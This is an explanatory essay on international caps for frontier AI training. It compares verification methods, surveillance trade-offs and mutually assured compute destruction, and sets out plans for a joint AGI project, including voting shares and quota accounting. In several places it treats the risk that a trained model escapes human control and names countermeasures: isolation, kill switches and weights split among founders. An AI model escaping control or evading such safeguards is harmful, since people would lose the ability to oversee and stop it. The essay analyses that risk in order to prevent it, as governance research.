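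Irving prefers that a company stop first and resume training if others do not follow. The company would announce that it had stopped capabilities research, or at least its frontier training runs, and move its staff to alignment and products. It could define the pause to suit its teams, then adjust the definition as others joined. Because it would keep its researchers and its income, it could restart more easily than if it had dismissed the researchers.

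A national cap could expire in the same way. If China would take a year to catch up after an American halt, and closed the gap steadily, a six-month cap would use up about half of the lead. But a rival that knew the expiry date could stall negotiations until then. The government would also need to define in advance what counts as a rival joining the cap, or companies would lobby for an interpretation that let it lapse.

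A more flexible cap would change with the rival's conduct. The AI Futures Project suggests this for its limit on each company's risk. The United States could respond in kind if China regulated similarly, and relax the limit if China accelerated. Companies could also reduce risk in small steps, with each step observed by the others before they matched it. The group considers this approach fragile because any one company could restart the race.

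Chip controls could slow the rival and so make it safer to adopt a cap first. RAND expects controls to matter more as training needs larger clusters. Goldstein and Salib go further and propose that the United States be ready to restrict trade with China to bring it into a mutual deal. The threat would have to come with terms China could accept, unlike the American chip quotas of 2025, which offered the restricted countries little in return.

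### What each side would have to check

A mutual cap on total compute would require each country to find the other's sites and count the chips in them. Limits on training or research would also require each country to know how the other used its chips.

| What to check | Main methods | How ready they are |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Satellite images, electricity use | Work for most sites above 10 megawatts, but smaller ones can stay hidden |
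| Chip counts | Declarations, serial numbers, tracking from the factory | Inspectors could start with existing records, which omit smuggled chips |
| Workloads | Auditors, job logs, network taps, chips that report their own work | Auditors could start within one country, but rivals lack hardware that both would trust |

The top of Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, would be 5 percent of China's compute at the end of 2025. That much hidden compute is tolerable if the aim is a rough balance between countries, but it is far too much under a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, because it could complete such a run in a few hours.

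Chatham House reports that the Chip Security Act, which was moving through Congress in April, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. The bill targets smuggling, but the location records could also help inspectors track chips under a treaty.

Workloads are the hardest to check. Even if chips could report what they were running, each side would have to trust hardware in the other's possession.

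The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by harsh penalties would be enough to hold companies to a cap within one country. But a government has far more ways to cheat than a company. It could tamper with chips inside its own data centres or interfere with the factories that supply the inspectors' equipment. The group therefore wants to develop devices that monitor the network connections between chips, and ways to convert data centres so they can only do inference. If a crisis came before these were ready, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other it had stopped training.

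The same percentage error in an audit is a larger amount of computing power for a country that has more of it. If an audit of the whole United States had the 6 percent error that Larsen and Dean think achievable for company disclosures, the error would be 0.54 of its 9 units, more than half of China's total. China would therefore have good reason to demand stricter audits of the United States than the United States would need of China.

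Some of the preparation could begin before either country agrees to a cap, and it would be useful under almost any of the designs above. IFP recommends that the U.S. and Chinese governments use their existing AI dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss pacing at their September meeting.

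### Would inspection become surveillance?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects that the plan would let governments read almost anything people do with AI. Optical taps in data centres would give inspectors physical access to readable traffic. The AI Futures Project expects the whole economy to depend on AI by then, so the taps could expose business plans, political strategy and private conversations. Plan A would also ban advanced new open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines.

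The plan reserves some computing power for services that keep no record of their users' conversations. The critic puts the worldwide ceilings at 100,000 H100-equivalents with this protection for consumers, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion with none. Full protection would therefore cover about a millionth of the total. The critic adds that the plan has an elaborate mechanism to stop either country from breaking the deal, but nothing comparable to stop both from dropping the privacy rules.

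One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how governments and companies used it. The author thought only Plan S, the complete pause, could plausibly be less frightening in this respect, but conceded that Plan A would work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more private computing.

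That concession weakens the objection to the plan as a whole but strengthens the case for changing those two details. Another commenter doubted that governments would choose the more private version, since a version without privacy rules would give them more power. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing and then have their memories wiped, so that no human inspector would see the content, though citizens would still have to trust whoever ran the auditing system.

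The type of cap also affects how much inspectors need to see. They can count chips without reading anything users write. To enforce a limit on capabilities research, however, they must distinguish research from customer service, so the company disclosures proposed in November include transcripts. People who worry most about surveillance may therefore prefer a cap on chip holdings, even though it restricts harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

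### Large stocks of chips make cheating more dangerous

A cap that limits research but lets countries keep buying chips would make its own collapse more dangerous. Plan A would pause software progress from about 2030 while total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought compares this growing stock of chips to dry tinder around a fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times (5^2) as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times (5^4) as fast, and the same process could take as little as a day.

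Under a deal in which an international consortium decides which of the algorithms that companies publish are too dangerous to use, a country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden ones at once. Fear that a rival might do so would give each country a reason to cheat first.

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, where the United States could. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. Forethought doubts that a country could detect cheating and destroy the chips within a few days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. If the United States cheated, China could either join the race and keep its own data centres, or destroy the American ones and lose its own. It would also have to destroy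 the chip factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres, and by then those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

Evidence of a violation would probably be less clear than in a nuclear crisis. The critic of Plan A's surveillance points out that radar can show missiles in the air, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The critic also complains that the plan has no procedure short of destruction for settling such disputes. In one scene, the two presidents shout at each other over a Chinese company's breakthrough until they agree to ban it. The plan's author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that publishing research and negotiating case by case would still be better than today's arrangements.

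Forethought suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres automatically after a violation. That would remove the temptation to hesitate, but also the chance to correct a false alarm.

Forethought's preferred alternative is to stop building chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. This has drawbacks too, because secret projects can steal algorithms more easily than chips, and larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people cannot follow. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall. It would start by limiting hardware because governments could add chips later but would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy existing ones.

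## Could a joint international project be allowed above the cap?

Some plans would let a sanctioned joint project, an AI project that several states run together, use more compute than the cap allows anyone else. Supporters want someone to keep studying powerful models while the cap limits companies, and they want many countries to share the benefits. The plans differ on who would belong, who would make decisions, and whether the project would have its own limit.

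### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would make cloud companies block training runs outside the consortium above a set size, and the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China might start the consortium with a few other countries, but any nation could join.

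MAGIC would work in a single, heavily guarded facility with no internet connection, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists could go to prison for leaking secrets and would be barred from similar work after leaving. They would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

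Members would share the results, at first scientific discoveries such as new medicines and later also the profits from general-purpose systems. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule and no formula for dividing the gains. They also admit that open membership conflicts with secrecy, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while only vetted researchers saw the most advanced work. Some safety research would be dangerous to publish. For example, a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest existing models much stronger.

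*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) would give MAGIC more power. MAGIC would set the cap for everyone else, lower it as methods improved, and decide how much risk companies could take below it. MAGIC could exceed the cap itself once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that doing so was safe. The draft treaty that Miotti co-wrote the same year contains no such exemption.

Neither MAGIC paper limits the laboratory's compute, but Bilge's 2023 draft caps its joint laboratory's training runs at 250 times the size allowed for companies.

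### An American-led project

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading Western AI and chip companies. Private companies could still train frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or perhaps only to the partnership. Others could get those chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation.

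Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting its allies, because a vote could end in deadlock or go against Washington. The computing clusters would be in the United States. Allies' citizens could use the models over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. The project would have no FLOP limit, but members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster, based on how the last one had gone. China could not join, because Belfield considers the risk of theft too high.

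The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published as work in progress. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares. Members could train a model above 10^27 FLOP outside the project only with the project's approval and under oversight to check that the model could not do much AI research by itself.

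The project would have no such limits. It would hire one or more AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

| Plan | Members | Who decides | Custody of model weights | Limit on the project | Benefits |
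|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any country | No voting rule | One isolated laboratory | Must prove each step safe | Shared fairly among members, no formula |
| Belfield | US and democratic allies | US, after consulting allies | US, with licensed copies possible | New funding decision for each cluster | Access for members, US first |
| Forethought | Nine founders, others may buy in | Weighted votes, 52% for the US | Encrypted and split among founders | Safety policy that members agree by two-thirds vote | Profits by investment, plus 10% of shares for cooperative countries |

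### Plans that exempt an activity, or nobody

Other authors, including Yudkowsky as well as Scholefield and colleagues, would exempt nobody from the cap. *A Narrow Path* postpones the question by leaving its joint research body to a later phase.

Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for particular activities, such as medical AI, whoever carries them out. They reject a joint project to build superintelligence for now, because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align such a system with human values. However, they list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. Governments would also want years of successful alignment research and strong controls on misuse before starting it.

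In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, an international consortium decides what others may train. Many companies keep developing AI within their countries' quotas, but they must avoid methods the consortium prohibits. The consortium also tries to make progress come mainly from larger training runs and less from better algorithms.

### If the cap marks a real danger

One reader of the 2023 treaty draft objected to exempting MAGIC from the cap, whether the cap is low or high. If it is so low that exceeding it is safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it could be catastrophic, letting MAGIC exceed it is just as dangerous, because a model that escapes human control is a threat whoever trained it. The reader also thought that people could accept a rule without exceptions, but not one that reserved a deadly technology for a supposedly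 more responsible group.

This is a strong objection if danger begins at a definite size. But a cautious cap would leave a margin below the level that governments fear, and runs inside that margin might be risky without being sure to end badly. Suppose each run has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If companies carry out 20 runs, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99^20 = about 18 percent

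If each training run has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that escapes control, the chance that at least one of 20 runs does so is about 18 percent. If a joint project carries out only one run, the chance is 1 percent. This comparison assumes that the risks are independent. If every model of that size would escape control because the training method is flawed, one run is as bad as 20. A joint project that did one run a year would also reach 18 percent after 20 years, unless it became safer along the way.

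The case for exempting a joint project from the cap depends on whether it would be more careful than companies. Supporters expect better security, less pressure to race and a higher standard of proof.

Better security would mainly prevent theft and misuse. An isolated building might slow an escaping model, but the project's members want to use its models, and every connection to users weakens the isolation. More members would also mean more potential spies. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret. The project did keep its secret from the public, but Belfield points out that several of its members, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, spied for the Soviet Union.

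The pressure to race would disappear only if the project had no serious competitor. MAGIC might achieve that, with both the United States and China as members. Belfield's partnership would exclude China and rely on chip restrictions to keep it behind. Forethought wants larger training runs so that its project can get far enough ahead to slow down at critical moments. It accepts that this would bring human-level AI sooner, which makes its project a poor fit for a cap meant to delay superintelligence.

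A higher standard of proof would help most. Miotti wants developers to show that their models are safe before building them, but concedes that experts do not yet know how. If MAGIC applied that standard to itself, it might spend years below the cap. That time could still be useful, because its staff would be working on how to show that a model is safe. But governments that had paid for the laboratory and expected cures and profits from it would have a reason to accept weaker evidence.

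The other half of the dilemma is political, because an exemption would set different rules for different countries, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. The treaty recognises some countries as nuclear-weapon states and forbids the rest to acquire the weapons. Scher and colleagues note that it probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but that India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside and built weapons anyway, and North Korea left. An unequal rule can therefore last for decades, but for superintelligence, even a few countries outside the rule might be too many.

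### The project as a concentration of power

If a joint project were the only one allowed to build the most powerful systems, whoever controlled it could have more power than any company has today. Belfield calls the partnership "an additional concentration", which might reduce the number of frontier projects from four to one. Forethought also lists concentrated power among its main doubts about an international project, but thinks a purely American government project would be worse. Under Scher and colleagues' ban, nobody would have that power for the time being. They think one to ten people might control the first superintelligence on the current path.

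Belfield's partnership gives allies no vote. They could complain, or leave and take their money, chips and researchers. The threat to leave is serious while the partnership still needs to build its clusters. It is weaker once the partnership has trained a very powerful model on American soil, because an ally that leaves then loses access to the model while the United States keeps it.

Forethought's proposal has more safeguards. Each of the nine founding countries would hold part of the model's encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could combine them. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Members would also agree on limits to the model's instructions, so that it could not be loyal to one country or person.

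These measures would make it harder for the American government to seize the project, but not impossible. Splitting the weights protects a stored copy better than a running one, because a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. The United States could also try to disable the kill switches on its own territory before breaking the agreement.

The votes contain a larger gap. The American government would get 52 percent of the shares, the other eight founders 15 percent between them, and all cooperative countries 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale, including to companies, which could not vote. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would be:

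52 / 77 = 67.5 percent

That is just above two thirds. Under the plan's summary, six of the nine founders would still have to agree, so four allies could block a major decision. But the draft treaty text in the appendix leaves out this requirement. Read literally, it would let the United States make major decisions alone, including amendments to the treaty. Forethought expects many of the plan's details to be wrong, and this omission would be easy to fix.

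MAGIC has a different weakness, because it would set the limits for everyone else. It could lower the cap to keep competitors small, and nobody outside it would have the expertise to dispute the change. Belfield avoids this by suggesting that a separate international agency oversee the partnership. Separating the two roles seems worth copying whatever the voting rule.

### Votes and shares at CERN and Intelsat

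Supporters of a joint project often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's member states have one vote each and contribute roughly in proportion to national income. Belfield sees CERN mainly as a model for funding expensive equipment, because its members decided on each larger particle accelerator separately. But physics experiments have little military value, so countries have less reason to fight over who controls CERN. The United States would probably not accept one vote among many in a project that could decide the balance of power.

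Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is closer to what an American government might accept. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on each country's use of the network, estimated from its international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed that it would always have at least 50.5 percent.

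Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent of the votes beyond the United States' own, so some European members had to agree. If members could not settle certain questions within 60 days, including budgets and launches, another 8.5 percent was enough. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent. The United States could therefore overcome a European veto on those questions, but it always needed some allies. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

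Members also received satellite service, free access to technical information and a return on their investment. Companies from any country could compete for contracts, but members had no guaranteed share of the work. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969 and had almost no international competition for over a decade.

The allies accepted American control of Intelsat partly because the 1964 agreement was temporary. A new agreement took effect in 1973. It limited the United States to 40 percent of the votes and took management away from the American company that had run the system. By the 1980s, regional satellite networks were competing with Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

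Forethought's AI project would also start with a temporary agreement, which members would replace within five years of building human-level AI or by 2045, whichever came first. Waiting five years could be too late, because a superintelligence might make allies unnecessary, which the satellite network did not. Countries that want a fairer agreement would have more leverage before the project succeeds, while it still needs Dutch lithography machines or Japanese chipmaking materials.

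### Plan A's missing decision procedure

Plan A's consortium would make decisions at least as important as Intelsat's, but the plan sets out no voting rule. The July critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario objects to the scene in which two presidents shout at each other over a Chinese company's discovery of a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while they work. Such learning would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests done before release, because a model could pick up new abilities afterwards.

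In the scenario, countries ban whatever a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe. The critic argues that agreements exist to replace this kind of power contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute-settlement procedure that is supposed to produce different results from bargaining power alone. The critic also doubts that the lack of a tie-breaking rule is accidental, because any rule that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

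Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still be better than the present situation, and he replied that the group would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one that worked. The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop countries from signing, because a rival might destroy their data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China, for instance, might decide it could manage without advanced chips better than the United States could.

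Both could be right, since an arrangement can be better than the present and still be unacceptable to every government. The two governments could close part of that gap by agreeing in advance what happens when they disagree. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the existing limit stays in place unless both the United States and China agree to change it. If Plan A treated new training methods the same way, the Chinese company would have to wait until both governments approved. A deadlock would then keep new methods on hold, which is the cautious outcome but could also delay harmless products.

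The commenter who doubted that governments would keep Plan A's privacy rules also doubted that they would keep any protection against concentrated power. That doubt applies equally to a joint laboratory, so outside countries would have to insist on the protections while they still had something to withhold.

### Whose quota would a joint run use?

If a cap applies only to individual training runs, an agreement can permit the joint project to do larger ones. National quotas like Plan A's also require a decision about whose total the project's compute counts towards. The project could have a separate allowance, members could each give it part of their quotas, or the agreement could divide each run's compute among members' quotas by a fixed formula.

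Suppose states A, B and C are allowed to use 60, 30 and 10 units of compute a year for training, and their joint project needs 30 units for one large run.

| Rule | Left for A | Left for B | Left for C | Joint project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint project | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Separate allowance | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 130 |
| Pooled quotas, with A giving 10, B 15 and C 5 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 100 |
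| Charged in proportion to quotas | 42 | 21 | 7 | 30 | 100 |
| Charged equally | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

A separate allowance is the easiest to negotiate, because nobody gives anything up. But it raises the world's total by 30 percent, and members would have a reason to keep enlarging the allowance or to move their national research into the project.

Pooling quotas keeps the total at 100, but the participants must negotiate how much each contributes. B might offer half its quota in return for more votes, and A and C would have to decide whether to give B that much influence.

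If the project's compute is counted against the three states' quotas in proportion to their size, the balance between the states stays at six to three to one. Counting an equal amount against each quota suits a project with equal votes, but C would have no training compute left for itself. Counting it by votes has the advantage that states with more control give up more of their quotas. Under Forethought's shares, 52 percent of each run would count towards the American quota.

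The agreement would also have to say whether a training run counts towards the total of the country where it takes place. In Belfield's plan, all of the partnership's clusters would be in the United States, so such a rule would count every run towards the American total, even if allies had paid for much of it. Once the model was finished, it would make more sense to count each copy towards the total of the state that ran it.

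None of these rules would make the run safer, because a 30-unit run is the same size whether the agreement counts it against the caps of one state, three states or none. If the cap is meant to prevent a dangerous system, the project needs its own limit on the size of a run and someone outside the project with the power to block one.
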